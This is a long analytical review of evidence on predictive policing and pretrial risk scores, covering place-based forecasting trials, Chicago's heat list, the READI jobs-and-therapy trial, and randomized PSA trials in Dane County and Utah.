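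Mohler and colleagues report that patrols guided by the algorithm reduced crime by 7.4%, or 4.3 crimes per division per week. They used a regression to test whether, among algorithm days, crime was lower when officers spent more minutes in the boxes. The 7.4% is therefore a reduction relative to no patrol, not relative to analyst days. The standard error implies a 95% interval of roughly 1% to 14%. On analyst days, the estimated effect of patrol was about half as large and not statistically significant, but the difference between the two estimates could easily be due to chance.

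The experiment randomized the maps but not the time officers spent patrolling the boxes. Officers visited boxes when they had time, and they would have had less time on days with a lot of crime. Patrol time could therefore be associated with lower crime even if the patrols had no effect.

The size of the effect is also hard to explain. In Southwest, the only Los Angeles division with a silent test, the algorithm's boxes contained 4.7% of crime when officers were not acting on them. Preventing all of those crimes would reduce the total by less than the 7.4% effect, so patrols would also have had to deter crime outside the boxes. Mohler and colleagues think they do, because an offender who sees an officer may avoid committing crimes for hours.

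According to the paper's counts, police in Foothill recorded 346 crimes on the 62 days randomly assigned to the algorithm and 347 on the 62 assigned to the analyst. In Southwest the totals were 981 and 986, over 117 days each. North Hollywood averaged 8.7 crimes on algorithm days and 8.9 on analyst days. Overall, crime was about 1% lower with the algorithm, which could easily be chance. Replacing the analyst's map with the algorithm's made no visible difference to crime, though patrolling the boxes may have reduced it on both kinds of day.

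The authors disclosed that they had a stake in the result. Mohler and Brantingham co-founded PredPol, three others sat on its board of advisors, and the remaining two worked for the police forces in the study. Ratcliffe and colleagues, by contrast, declared no financial interest in HunchLab.

### Shreveport

Police in Shreveport ran the most direct test of forecasting against ordinary hot-spot policing. For seven months in 2012, officers in six districts worked overtime to target property crime. In three districts, they went to places chosen by the police department's own statistical model, and in the other three, they went to recent clusters of crime. RAND, a US research institute, published an evaluation in 2014.

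The model divided each treated district into cells 400 feet across. Every month it colored a cell orange if it estimated a 40 to 60% chance of at least one property crime there over the next month, and red if the chance was higher. These estimates were too high. When the department checked the model against crimes from late 2011, the chance of a crime in a red cell was only 25%. Still, the orange and red cells together contained 48% of property crimes.

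Compared with the same months of the previous year, property crime fell by about 40 crimes per treated district and 24 per control district. The difference of 16 crimes, about 5%, was not statistically significant. RAND's standard error implies that the effect could be anywhere from roughly 120 fewer crimes per district to 90 more.

With only six districts, the experiment was unlikely to produce a statistically significant result. RAND describes the districts as matched pairs, but the police department did not randomize within pairs. It first drew two of four high-crime districts to receive the forecasts, then one of two districts with less crime. The first draw had six possible results and the second had two, making 12 possible assignments. Even if the forecasts had no effect, the assignment drawn would have had a one-in-12 chance, or 8.3%, of showing the largest crime drop of the 12. The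 usual threshold for significance is 5%, so a test based only on the random draw could not have reached it, however well the forecasts worked.

RAND used tests that treated each month in each district as a separate observation. These tests can reach statistical significance, but they rely on stronger assumptions. RAND calculated that, even with these tests, crime would have had to fall by around 30% for the trial to have a good chance of detecting the drop.

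The districts followed the forecasting part of the plan closely. Analysts delivered the maps and, from the third month, added daily updates on recent crimes, emergency calls and police stops. But the monthly meetings where commanders were supposed to agree on tactics for the flagged places never happened.

Two treated districts shared a commander, who kept two cars, each with two officers, free from routine calls. These officers stopped people for minor violations, checked them for warrants and asked residents about burglaries. In the third district, officers worked alone, also answered routine calls, and concentrated on drugs and truancy. Some came to think the work was a waste of time and fuel, and others preferred other overtime work. There were also too few air-conditioned cars for the Louisiana summer.

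Across all three districts, monthly overtime fell from 1,316 hours in July to 410 in September and 351 in December.

During the first four months, property crime in the two districts with the shared commander fell by 35% relative to their control districts. This doesn't establish that the program worked until the police stopped making an effort, because the treated districts' largest monthly advantage over the control districts came in September, after overtime had dropped by almost two-thirds. RAND also ran many comparisons, which makes a few chance findings likely, and found gaps of similar size between the two groups in years before the trial.

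In November and December, the control districts greatly increased their own special patrols because they expected thefts of holiday presents, and the advantage reversed. Over the whole trial, control districts used 5,999 hours of officer time and treated districts used 5,233, which is the main reason RAND estimated that the forecasting program cost 6 to 10% less. Some of that saving came from shifts that the treated districts could not fill, so it is weak evidence that forecasts make policing cheaper.

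### What forecasts add to ordinary hot-spot maps

RAND researchers riding with Shreveport officers heard them say, when they saw a new map, that they already knew where the hot spots were. The forecasts flagged mostly the same cells each month. Officers in Elgin, Illinois, had a similar complaint about PredPol, according to a thesis by the city's police chief. If forecasts and experienced officers choose mostly the same places, switching from one to the other cannot change crime much. Forecasts may be more useful where many officers are new, as RAND also suggested.

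The evidence that patrol itself reduces crime is stronger, at least when officers patrol for many hours. Mohler and colleagues describe an earlier Philadelphia experiment that selected 120 hot spots using three years of crime records, without a forecasting algorithm. Officers patrolled half of them on foot for 16 hours a day, five days a week, and those places had 23% fewer crimes than the others. The hope is that forecasting could place officers well enough to achieve a similar reduction in far fewer hours, but none of the three trials shows that it can.

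The algorithm's accuracy advantage in Los Angeles was small, which also limits how much more crime it could prevent. In Southwest, its boxes contained 2.6 percentage points more of the division's crime than the analyst's. If patrols prevented every crime inside the boxes and none elsewhere, using the algorithm would reduce total crime by 2.6 points more than using the analyst's map. Compared with the seven-day map, the algorithm could add at most 1.8 points. Real patrols prevent only some of these crimes, so the gain would be smaller unless deterrence spreads well beyond the boxes.

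A 2018 report by the US National Academies, which Taylor and Ratcliffe quote, found too few rigorous studies to draw firm conclusions about either the software or the police tactics that go with it. The National Institute of Justice's *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* (2018), which covers a trial the agency paid for, similarly concluded that the results made it difficult to judge whether a department would benefit from switching from hot-spot policing to forecasts.

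A more useful trial would keep the officers, hours and tactics the same and randomly alternate between a forecast and a map of the past year's crime. The Los Angeles trial showed that a police force can switch maps daily without officers noticing. Tracking patrol cars by GPS would also show how much time they spent in each place.

### Why a low hit rate doesn't settle the question

In Plainfield, New Jersey, PredPol's forecasts almost never matched a reported crime. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) compared 23,631 forecasts made between February and December 2018 with crimes reported to the city's police. It counted a forecast as correct if a crime of the predicted type occurred in the predicted area during the predicted shift. Only 0.6% of the forecasts for robbery and aggravated assault were correct, and 0.1% of those for burglary. The accompanying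 news story, *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023), reports that fewer than 100 forecasts across all crime types were correct.

No forecaster could have scored well on this measure, because the software made 80 forecasts a day and police recorded only 336 crimes of the relevant types in the whole period. Even if each crime had fallen in a different predicted box, the hit rate would have been only 1.4%. In the Los Angeles silent test, the algorithm's hit rate was about 1% per box, and the analyst's was just under half that.

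A fairer measure is the share of crimes that fell within the boxes. In Plainfield, this was 34 of 336, or 10%. The Markup judged the software slightly better than throwing darts at a map, but it did not report how many crimes would have fallen within randomly placed boxes. Without that figure, it is hard to tell whether 10% is good.

Hit rates also become misleading once officers act on the forecasts. If a patrol prevents a burglary that the software correctly predicted, the forecast counts as a miss. The journalists therefore excluded the 129 forecasts where records showed a police visit. Plainfield officials said that even those visits were coincidences and that they never used the software to direct patrols, so the city's data cannot show whether acting on the forecasts would have reduced crime.

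Because the hit rate was so low, nearly every visit to a flagged box would have sent officers to a place where nobody went on to report the predicted crime. The criminologist David Weisburd told The Markup that this does harm beyond wasting time, because encounters with police can go badly. The harm is greater if the boxes cluster in poor or minority neighborhoods, as The Markup had earlier found they did across 38 jurisdictions.

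### What became of the products

PredPol changed its name to Geolitica in 2021. In 2023, as Geolitica prepared to close at the end of the year, SoundThinking (formerly ShotSpotter) hired its engineers and began moving its customers to SoundThinking's own patrol-management product. SoundThinking said it had not bought any of Geolitica's crime-prediction code. In 2018, SoundThinking had bought HunchLab and renamed it Missions.

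Plainfield paid $20,500 for its first year of PredPol and later dropped it. A police captain there told The Markup that the department might have done better to spend the money on a summer mentoring program for children. Elgin also stopped using the software. When the journalists asked the 37 other departments in their earlier investigation for an arrest that resulted directly from a prediction, none could name one.

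Geolitica was putting less emphasis on forecasts even before it closed. In 2022 it offered the police in San Ramon, California, three levels of service. Only the most expensive included automated daily guidance on where to patrol, and San Ramon bought the cheapest.

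## Do lists of high-risk people prevent violence?

The main evidence on police heat lists comes from Chicago. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood of RAND, 2016) found no sign that the city's first list protected the people on it, though police were more likely to arrest them for shootings. A later randomized trial in Chicago also used predictions to find men at high risk, but offered them jobs and therapy, with mixed results.

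### How Chicago built its first list

Earlier research found that people with social ties to homicide victims are more likely to become victims themselves. Researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology used arrest records to turn this finding into a score. If police arrested Andre and Ben together, and Ben was later murdered, Andre had a direct link to a homicide victim. If police had also arrested Carl with Andre, Carl had an indirect link.

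The model counted each person's links over the past five years and gave recent ones more weight. Estimated risk rose more and more steeply as links accumulated. The model used no other information, not even a person's own history of violence. It predicted who would be a homicide victim, not who would shoot. For some people with many links, the estimated risk was thousands of times that of the general public. Those estimates were probably artifacts of the curve, so the highest score on the list was "500+".

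Police headquarters planned to list the 20 highest scorers in each of the city's 22 districts, plus everyone else who scored 500 or higher. Staff then revised the selection using their own intelligence information, which left some of the highest scorers off. The final list of March 2013, called the Strategic Subjects List, had 426 names.

District commanders received the names with almost no instructions. Headquarters encouraged them to use the department's existing gang strategy, which allowed tougher legal penalties, but officers reported using it for very few people. In seven districts, commanders sent officers to find listed people, usually at home. In ten, officers were supposed to contact listed people if they happened to notice them. The other five mixed the two approaches. Only one district had a formal program, in which the commander or a deputy visited people with a nonprofit that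 arranged services.

Saunders and colleagues also watched 48 presentations at the meetings where commanders answered for crime in their areas. About two-thirds never mentioned the list. The advice senior officers did give included finding ways to detain listed people for longer instead of arresting them for minor offenses.

### What happened to the people on it

The police refused to choose names at random, so the researchers had to construct a comparison group. The district quotas and the staff's revisions had kept many people with high scores off the list, which made it easier to find unlisted people to compare with those on it. The researchers started with 17,754 people who had at least one link to a homicide victim, then gave the most weight to those who resembled the listed people in age, race, arrest history and score. After weighting, the comparison group had an effective sample size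 of about 273. Listed people still had somewhat higher scores, and the researchers adjusted for that in the analysis.

The table compares the two groups over the following year. A ratio of 1 means no difference. The ranges follow from the paper's standard errors.

| Outcome | Listed people relative to similar unlisted people | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Victim of a shooting | 0.80 | 0.37 to 1.75 |
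| Victim of a murder | 1.04 | 0.28 to 3.9 |
| Arrested for murder | 1.57 | 0.64 to 3.9 |
| Arrested for a shooting | 2.88 | 1.24 to 6.7 |

The list had no detectable effect on whether the people on it were shot, but the estimate is imprecise. The true effect could be anything from a reduction of more than half in these shootings to an increase of three-quarters. A large benefit would be surprising, though, given how little most districts did with the names.

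Homicides across Chicago fell by about four a month after the list came out. The estimated drop was similar or larger when the analysis used any of the six previous months as the release date, so the decline had already begun. The list was also too small to affect the city's total. Only 3 of the 405 people murdered in the following year were on it.

### Why police arrested more listed people for shootings

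The arrest finding rests on nine arrests among listed people and five in the comparison group. Police attention may have led listed people to commit more shootings, but Saunders and colleagues doubt this because listed people did not become victims more often and nobody in the department described a surge. The dates of the shootings could have helped test this explanation, since the list cannot have caused a shooting that came before it. But police records gave dates for only five of the nine shootings, four of which came after the list.

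Closer surveillance might also have led police to catch more shooters. Listed people were about 50% more likely to have at least one recorded street contact, though officers may simply have filled in more contact cards for them. The extra contact did not statistically explain the extra arrests, but that test is weak because there were so few arrests.

The police department offered a simpler explanation. After a shooting, officers looked at people on the list as possible suspects, even though it was a forecast of who might be murdered. *Predicting and Preventing Gun Violence* (Bhatt, Heller and colleagues, 2023) cites figures showing that police made an arrest in only 5% of Chicago's non-fatal shootings in 2016, so the list could easily have affected whom they arrested. Saunders and colleagues suggest that using the list this way may have helped police identify more perpetrators. It may also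 have led them to the wrong people, and arrest data cannot show which happened.

The listed people may also have differed from the comparison group before they were listed. Headquarters staff used their own information to choose among high scorers, and they may have picked people whom officers already suspected of violence. The comparison group could not account for suspicions missing from the data.

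Finally, the result could be luck. Its p-value, the chance of a gap at least this large if the list had no effect, was about 0.014, but the researchers tested five outcomes. Multiplying the p-value by five, a standard and cautious correction for the number of tests, gives 0.07. I therefore treat the arrest finding as a warning about how police may use such a list rather than as a reliable estimate of its effect.

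### From 426 names to almost 400,000

Later versions dropped the co-arrest links. According to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020), the fifth version used a person's age at latest arrest, arrests for violence, weapons and drugs, and past injuries as a victim of shootings or assaults. It also used gang affiliation and whether the person's involvement in crime was rising. Everyone arrested in the previous four years received a score, a total of 399,412 people by July 2018. This rule could include someone arrested for speeding but excluded gunshot victims with no arrests.

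Police also came to use the scores for more than warning visits. Commanders could use them to help select people for tougher prosecution, and from 2015 officers wrote them into arrest reports. Any sworn officer could look up the scores, and the department shared them with the sheriff, prosecutors and the mayor's office.

Many officers misunderstood what the scores meant. One district commander estimated that 95% of people with a score were gang members or associates, and an intelligence officer thought all of them were gang members. In the department's data, 16.3% were confirmed gang members. The scores were out of date, because nobody recalculated them between August 2016 and January 2019, and they included arrests that never led to a conviction. Someone who had received a warning visit could also face harsher charges after a later arrest.

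Nobody evaluated versions two through five. When RAND published its study of the first version, the police replied that they were already using the fifth. This made the study's findings less relevant, but the department had no evidence that the new version prevented violence either. By August 2019, the department had still not obtained a copy of the model from the researchers who built it. It ended the program that November, after receiving $3.8 million in federal grants.

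### Los Angeles

Los Angeles police started a comparable program, LASER, in 2011. It used technology from the data company Palantir and directed officers toward certain neighborhoods and people labeled "chronic offenders". After civil rights groups protested, the city's Police Commission ordered an audit. The LAPD Office of the Inspector General's resulting *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* found that police had run their data-driven programs inconsistently and sometimes kept poor records, according to MyNewsLA. Courthouse News reported that training was "informal". The department shut LASER down in 2019.

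Poor records hinder evaluation as well as management. In Chicago, researchers could at least compare people on the list with similar people who were not on it. Nobody can make that comparison without a reliable record of whom officers targeted and what they did.

### Jobs and therapy instead of police visits

READI Chicago worked in five of the city's most violent neighborhoods. It offered men cognitive behavioral therapy and 18 months of paid work, starting with jobs such as cleaning parks. In group therapy sessions, counselors taught the men to notice the thoughts that lead to violence and to practice other responses. Outreach workers mediated conflicts and helped with problems such as housing.

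The program found men in three ways. An algorithm used police records to rank men by their risk of being arrested for a violent gun crime, or being a victim of one, over the next 18 months. Outreach workers referred men they believed were at high risk, and the third group was men leaving jail or prison or on parole. Between 2017 and 2020, researchers randomly offered places to about half of 2,456 men and followed everyone for 20 months. Before the trial, 35% of the men had survived a shooting, and police had arrested them an average of 17 times.

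The men found through all three routes were in great danger. The control group had 11 shooting and homicide victimizations per 100 men during the follow-up, which Bhatt and colleagues calculate is 52 times the rate for the average Chicagoan.

The trial's main outcome combined shooting and homicide victimizations, arrests for shootings and homicides, and arrests for other serious violence. It improved slightly among men who took part, but chance could easily explain the change (p = 0.26). Arrests for shootings and homicides fell by 65% (p = 0.05 before adjusting for multiple tests). Because the researchers had tested three separate measures, they repeatedly reshuffled the data to estimate how often chance would produce a result this strong on at least one of them. This adjustment raised the p-value to 0.13.

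The next table shows the estimated changes per 100 men who started the program, with corrected p-values in brackets.

| Referral route | Share who started | Shooting and homicide victimizations | Shooting and homicide arrests | Other serious violence arrests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 37% | +6.4 (0.55) | −1.3 (0.57) | +4.7 (0.55) |
| Outreach workers | 78% | −5.6 (0.08) | −3.3 (0.03) | −0.6 (0.79) |
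| Leaving custody | 60% | −3.6 (0.82) | −0.5 (0.88) | −4.1 (0.56) |
| All men | 55% | −1.3 (0.83) | −2.2 (0.13) | +0.6 (0.73) |

Only the men referred by outreach workers clearly seemed to benefit. Their arrests for shootings and homicides fell by 79% and their victimizations by 43%. Their improvement on the combined measure remained significant after a correction for testing three referral routes (p = 0.03). The table corrects for the three measures within each route, but not for all nine combinations of route and measure. Correcting for all nine, by multiplying the uncorrected p-value by nine, would raise it from 0.009 to 0.08 for the outreach group's arrests. The result is promising but needs a second trial.

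The estimates for men the algorithm referred are too imprecise to show whether the program helped or harmed them, partly because so few of them started. Outreach workers often knew the men they referred, and staff said they passed over men who did not seem ready to take part. But willingness to start does not fully explain the difference in results between the two groups. Among the men outreach workers referred, the benefits appeared only in those whom the algorithm also placed in the upper half of predicted risk. Bhatt and colleagues suggest that human and algorithmic selection may work better together, though they call this analysis exploratory.

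They also estimate that READI saved society between $182,000 and $916,000 per participant, at a net cost of about $52,000. The estimate depends heavily on the fall in shooting and homicide arrests, about 15 fewer among the roughly 1,200 men offered a place. Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Rapid Employment and Development Initiative*, a summary by one of the study's funders, treats the findings as interim and stresses the lack of a significant effect on serious violence overall. In early 2023 the researchers were working on a 40-month follow-up.

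### Why most people on an accurate list will not shoot or be shot

Shootings are rare even among people with arrest records, so a list that catches most future shooters and victims will also include many other people. In a hypothetical city, 100,000 people have arrest records, and 1,000 of them will shoot someone or be shot in the next 18 months. A tool that flags 80% of those 1,000 people and only 5% of the other 99,000 would be far more accurate than the pretrial tools courts use.

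- It correctly flags 800 people.
- It also flags 4,950 people who will not be involved in a shooting.
- The list therefore has 5,750 names, and 86% of them are false alarms.

A stricter cutoff would shorten the list but miss more people. If the tool flagged half of the 1,000 people who would be involved in a shooting and 1% of everyone else, the list would have 1,490 names. About a third of the people listed would be involved in a shooting, but the list would miss the other 500.

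People on real lists have had a much higher risk of gun violence than the general public, but most people on each list were not involved in any. In the year after Chicago's first list came out, 6.8% of the people on it were shooting victims or arrested for a shooting. The developers of a later version said that 29% of its top 400 were involved in gun violence within 18 months. In READI's control group, the figure for men chosen by the algorithm was 17%, counting all violent gun crimes.

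### A good prediction still needs a useful response

In the imaginary city, a program that reached everyone on the longer list and cut their involvement in shootings by 10% would keep 80 people out of them. A police visit that changed nobody's behavior would prevent no shootings, even if the prediction for every person on the list were correct.

The harm from a false alarm also depends on the response. Someone who didn't need a job offer can turn it down, but a person whom police wrongly treat as a suspect may end up in jail. Accuracy still matters for programs that offer help, because they are expensive. Offering READI to all 5,750 people would cost about $300 million at its net cost per participant.

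No trial compared jobs with police visits, so READI doesn't prove that jobs work better. Its algorithm was good at finding men at high risk, but the trial showed no clear benefit for the men the algorithm chose.

Focused deterrence is a more promising response that also involves police contact. Police warn people at high risk of violence, while community groups offer them support. The R Street Institute cites a review of two dozen evaluations in which most such programs clearly reduced violence. But Saunders and colleagues note that these programs found people through police and community knowledge, not algorithms. They also note that most of the studies measured crime in the area rather than what happened to the people contacted.

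Pasco County's program shows how harmful the police response to a list can be. Former deputies said their leaders wanted them to pressure people until they moved away or sued. Four residents sued, and in 2024 the sheriff's office paid them $105,000, admitted violating residents' constitutional rights and agreed to end the program permanently.

### Person-based prediction in 2025 and 2026

The R Street Institute reports that stand-alone prediction programs have mostly disappeared, but that police now make similar inferences about people within larger systems. Real-time crime centers, for example, combine data from many sources, and some departments add facial recognition. The US Border Patrol flags drivers whose travel patterns look suspicious. The European Union's ban on predicting crime by profiling individuals took effect in February 2025.

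The institute cites no trial of whether these newer systems prevent violence. They may also be harder to evaluate than Chicago's first list, which had a release date and 426 known names. When a prediction is one of many pieces of information on an officer's screen, researchers need a record of which officers saw it and what they did next before they can measure its effect.

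## Do pretrial scores change outcomes? The randomized trials

Two randomized trials of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), one in Dane County, Wisconsin, and one in four Utah counties, tracked which cases came with a score, what the judge decided about bail and whether police arrested the defendant again. Newer police systems lack this kind of record. In both trials, judges' decisions moved slightly toward the tool's recommendations, but new arrests did not clearly change.

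### Dane County

The Community Justice Council in Dane County, Wisconsin, which includes Madison, wanted a risk tool but also wanted to test it locally. The council's 2024 press release, *Dane County CJC Learns Results of Multi-Year Justice Study*, mentions members' concern that such tools sometimes have unequal results.

The trial took cases from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. A clerk numbered each case as it arrived, and staff calculated the PSA for all of them. For even-numbered cases, staff gave a printout of the scores and the recommendation to the court commissioner, who acts as the judge at the first hearing; for odd-numbered cases, the commissioner decided without it. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) points out that prosecutors could not steer a case into either group, because only the clerk knew which number came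 next.

The main choice at these hearings is between a signature bond, which is release on a promise to return, and cash bail. Wisconsin has no bail bond companies, so defendants must deposit the money themselves. The type of bond does not always determine whether someone stays in jail, because some people pay cash bail and leave, and immigration officials or another court may ask the jail to keep someone who received a signature bond.

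Griffin, Danser and colleagues' *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* reported the final results in January 2024. Judges who saw the PSA ordered cash bail more often for people with high scores and less often for people with low ones. The changes were statistically significant but modest. The summary gives figures for people with a new-arrest score of 5, the second highest.

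| Decision, for people with a new-arrest score of 5 | Without the PSA | With the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 58% | 45% |
| Cash bail of $500 or less | 19% | 30% |
| Higher cash bail | 23% | 25% |

Release without cash therefore fell by 13 percentage points in this group, and almost all of the change was a move to low bail.

Outcomes hardly differed. Police made a new arrest before the case ended in 28% of cases with the PSA and 27% of cases without it. Griffin and colleagues also found no statistically significant difference in violent arrests, missed court dates, days in jail or measures of racial fairness.

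Data from the trial's first year, covering 1,891 people's first arrests, help explain how decisions could change while time in jail did not. The judge ordered a signature bond for 705 of the 943 people without a PSA printout and 705 of the 948 with one, or about 75% of each group. The printout mostly changed who had to pay. With the printout, the judge's use of cash bail rose from 43% to 52% when the recommendation was cash bail and fell from 15% to 11% when it was a signature bond, and the two shifts nearly canceled out.

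The PSA may also have made decisions more consistent. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020), an interim report on the trial, found strong evidence that bail types and amounts varied less when the judge had the printout. Some people would value that consistency even if it prevented no crime. There were also hints in the first-year data that the PSA made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for high-scoring men, but only 400 of the 1,891 defendants were women.

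### Why outcomes did not change

The trial rules out a common explanation for a null result, that judges ignored the tool. Griffin and colleagues offer two others as their best guesses.

One is that the scores did not separate risky people from safe ones well. In Dane County, people with high missed-court scores missed court only modestly more often than people with low ones, and the pattern was similar for new arrests. Results elsewhere are somewhat better. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *PSA Research Summary* (2021) reports AUC values from 0.55 to 0.68, depending on the place and the outcome, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

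The Dane County comparison may make the scores look worse than they are. It includes everyone who spent at least one day out of jail before their case ended. Someone with a high score who was in jail for most of their case had little opportunity to miss a hearing, so the high-score group's failure rate may understate its risk.

The second explanation is that bail changes few people's behavior. Griffin and colleagues estimate that only about 5% of arrested people are "deterrable", meaning that they would offend or miss court under one bail decision but not under a stricter one. If that is right, even a perfect forecast could do little good by informing bail decisions.

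This share is hard to estimate because nobody can see how the same person would behave both with and without cash bail. In their 2020 paper, Imai and colleagues estimate it by comparing people who have the same age, criminal history and scores but received different bail decisions. Suppose police rearrest 30% of those with a signature bond and 25% of those with cash bail. The difference, 5%, is the estimated share of people whom cash bail would keep from being rearrested.

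This works only if the paper record includes everything that both influenced the judge and predicts behavior. In Dane County, lawyers sometimes told the judge about a defendant's job, family and time in the community, which the researchers could not see. If the judge used such details to pick riskier people for cash bail, the comparison would understate bail's benefit. In the example, 33% of the people given cash bail might have been rearrested without it, in which case bail prevented arrests for 8% of them rather than 5%.

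The first-year counts fit the idea that low bail does little to prevent rearrest. Police rearrested 29% of people with signature bonds, 30% of those with cash bail of up to $1,000, and 14% of those with higher bail. These groups differed in other ways, so the figures do not prove that low bail is useless. People with high bail probably also spent more time in jail, which left them less time in which they could be rearrested. But at a score of 5, the PSA's main effect was to move people from signature bonds to low bail, the change these counts suggest has the least benefit.

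The 5% estimate is for bail decisions and doesn't cover detention. Detaining someone until trial prevents nearly all missed court dates and most crimes during that time, but it harms the defendant much more than bail does. Scores could therefore have larger effects in a court that used them to decide detention than they had in Dane County.

If the problem is that bail doesn't work well, a county would waste money on a more accurate tool and should look for something that works better than bail. According to Greiner and colleagues, Dane County had already begun to do this by expanding text message reminders for court dates, bringing people before a judge sooner and replacing some arrests with citations. These changes applied to both groups, so they do not bias the comparison, but they may have left less room for a score to improve outcomes.

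The comparison may also be flawed because the judge who decided cases without the PSA saw it in other cases and may have picked up its way of assessing risk. Decisions in the two groups would then look more alike than if some judges had never seen the tool. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions* used the Dane County data to simulate several judges and show how such exposure could shift the estimated effect on decisions. Imai and colleagues report evidence that one case's printout did not affect decisions in other cases, but a gradual change in the judge's habits would be harder to detect.

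### How large an effect could the trial have detected?

We can use the deterrable share to estimate how much the PSA could have reduced new arrests, and compare that estimate with the size of reduction the trial could detect.

Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the PSA raised agreement between the judge and the recommendation by 5.6 percentage points in the first-year data. In every 1,000 cases, that is a net change of about 56 decisions. If 5% of those 56 people respond to bail, the PSA changed the behavior of about three of them. The effect on new arrests would be at most

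5.6 percentage points × 0.05 = 0.28 percentage points

if the people whose decisions changed were typical defendants. The real effect would probably be smaller, because only a little more than half of the changes were moves to cash bail. The others were moves to release, which could allow a crime instead of preventing one.

The smallest change that a two-group trial can reliably detect is approximately

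2.8 × √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p is the usual rate of the outcome, and n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two groups. The factor of 2.8 corresponds to an 80% chance of finding a real effect at the usual 5% significance threshold. With a new-arrest rate of 28% and groups of 948 and 943 people, the result is 5.8 percentage points, or 58 people in every 1,000. A later version of the data has a new-arrest rate of 25%, which gives 5.6 points.

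The smallest effect that the trial's first year of data could detect was therefore about 20 times as large as the expected effect. Even perfect targeting would have had too small an effect to detect. If cash bail had prevented a new arrest for every person the PSA moved to it, and nobody the PSA moved to release had gone on to offend, new arrests would have fallen by about 30 in every 1,000 cases, roughly half the detectable amount.

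The full trial was larger. Dane County's *Quarterly Report to the Pretrial Subcommittee* counts 9,574 PSAs between June 2017 and December 2019, though some were for people arrested more than once. Ben-Michael and colleagues say the 1,891 cases were around 40% of those enrolled, which suggests about 4,700 in total. A trial with 4,700 cases could detect a change of about 3.7 percentage points, and one with 9,574 could detect a change of about 2.6.

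The final result is therefore good evidence against a large benefit, such as a fall in new arrests from 28% to 22%. It cannot exclude a very small one, and no practical trial could, because detecting a change of 0.28 points would take about 800,000 cases, far more than any county handles. A county can learn more by measuring how many decisions the score changes and how much those changes affect outcomes. Both are easier to measure, and both appear to be small in Dane County.

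### Utah

The Utah trial covered 9,855 first arrests in Davis, Morgan, Utah and Weber counties. Judges there make the first bail decision without a hearing or anyone speaking for the defendant. They log in to an online system to read the charges, a paragraph or two by the arresting officer, and any criminal history they choose to look up. In the trial, they also saw the PSA for a random half of defendants. The study left out people whose out-of-state records Utah's software could not read.

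Release rates can be calculated from Imai and colleagues' table of decisions, with "release" meaning that the judge did not require cash. Without the PSA, judges released 18.3% of all defendants (13.3% in line with the recommendation and 5.0% against it). With the PSA, they released 23.6% (18.0% in line with it and 5.6% against it). The increase of 5.3 percentage points is much too large to be due to chance, with a 95% interval of about 3.7 to 6.9 points.

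Their paper also reports how often police arrested people again within two years, for each combination of decision and recommendation. Weighting those rates by group size gives an overall rate of about 16% without the PSA and 17% with it. The difference is 0.8 percentage points (interval: −0.6 to 2.3). Judges required cash bail from fewer people, and the data show no clear sign that crime rose as a result, though a rise of up to about two points remains possible.

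The table below shows the Utah results alongside the first-year data from Dane County. The two places' new-arrest rates can't be compared, because the Utah data cover a longer follow-up period.

| | Dane County | Utah |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation was cash bail or stricter | 36% | 35% |
| Judge released without cash, no PSA | 74.8% | 18.3% |
| Judge released without cash, with PSA | 74.4% | 23.6% |
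| Decision matched recommendation, no PSA | 69.9% | 42.3% |
| Decision matched recommendation, with PSA | 75.5% | 48.3% |
| New arrest, no PSA | 28% | 16% |
| New arrest, with PSA | 27% | 17% |

The PSA framework's recommendations were about equally strict in Dane County and Utah, but Utah's judges were much stricter than Dane County's. Dane County's judge required cash from a quarter of defendants, fewer than the framework advised. Utah's judges required cash, or occasionally ordered detention, for nearly four-fifths, far more than it advised. The PSA raised agreement between judges and recommendations by about six percentage points in both places, but it moved decisions in opposite directions. When Dane County's judge disagreed with a recommendation, the recommendation was usually stricter, so the PSA mainly moved decisions toward cash bail for people with high scores. In Utah, it mainly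 moved decisions toward release. Among people recommended for release, Utah judges released 20% without the PSA and 28% with it.

Utah's procedure may explain some of the severity. A judge who reads only a police officer's account has little reason to be lenient, and may expect another judge to correct the decision at a later hearing. The trial cannot test this explanation because every case followed the same procedure.

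These results make it hard to say in general whether the PSA makes courts more lenient. A county can make a reasonable guess in advance by calculating scores for a few months without showing them to judges, then checking whether its judges are stricter or more lenient than the recommendations. If in most disagreements the judge demanded bail and the recommendation was release, the tool will probably reduce the use of bail. It may increase the use of bail where judges are already lenient. Even in Utah, judges who saw the PSA still required cash from most people recommended for release.

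### Triage scores

The Dane County results suggest that courts need to know how much bail would change a person's behavior, as well as how risky the person is. Imai and colleagues propose a "triage score" that combines the two. They sort defendants into four types according to what each person would do under either decision.

| Type | If released without cash | If given cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | No new arrest | No new arrest |
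| Preventable | New arrest | No new arrest |
| Backlash | No new arrest | New arrest |
| Hopeless | New arrest | New arrest |

A person might be in the backlash group if, for example, the strain of raising the money for bail pushes them into crime.

Suppose two defendants each have a 40% chance of a new arrest if released without cash bail. Bail would lower the first person's chance to 10% but leave the second person's at 40%. Their risk scores are the same, but bail is useful only for the first.

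Whether the judge should order bail even for the first person depends on how much harm bail does. Bail lowers this person's chance of a new arrest by 30 percentage points. If the court thinks one bail order does a fifth as much harm as one new crime, bail is worthwhile, because 0.3 is more than 0.2. If it thinks a bail order does half as much harm, release is better for both people.

The backlash type also complicates the 5% figure from Dane County, because the method in the 2020 paper assumes that bail never causes a crime. If it sometimes does, comparing similar people with and without bail gives only the preventable share minus the backlash share. A result of 5% could mean that bail prevents arrests for 5% of people and causes none, or that it prevents them for 8% and causes them for 3%. In the second case, a court would have more to gain than the 5% suggests from a score that distinguished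 the two groups.

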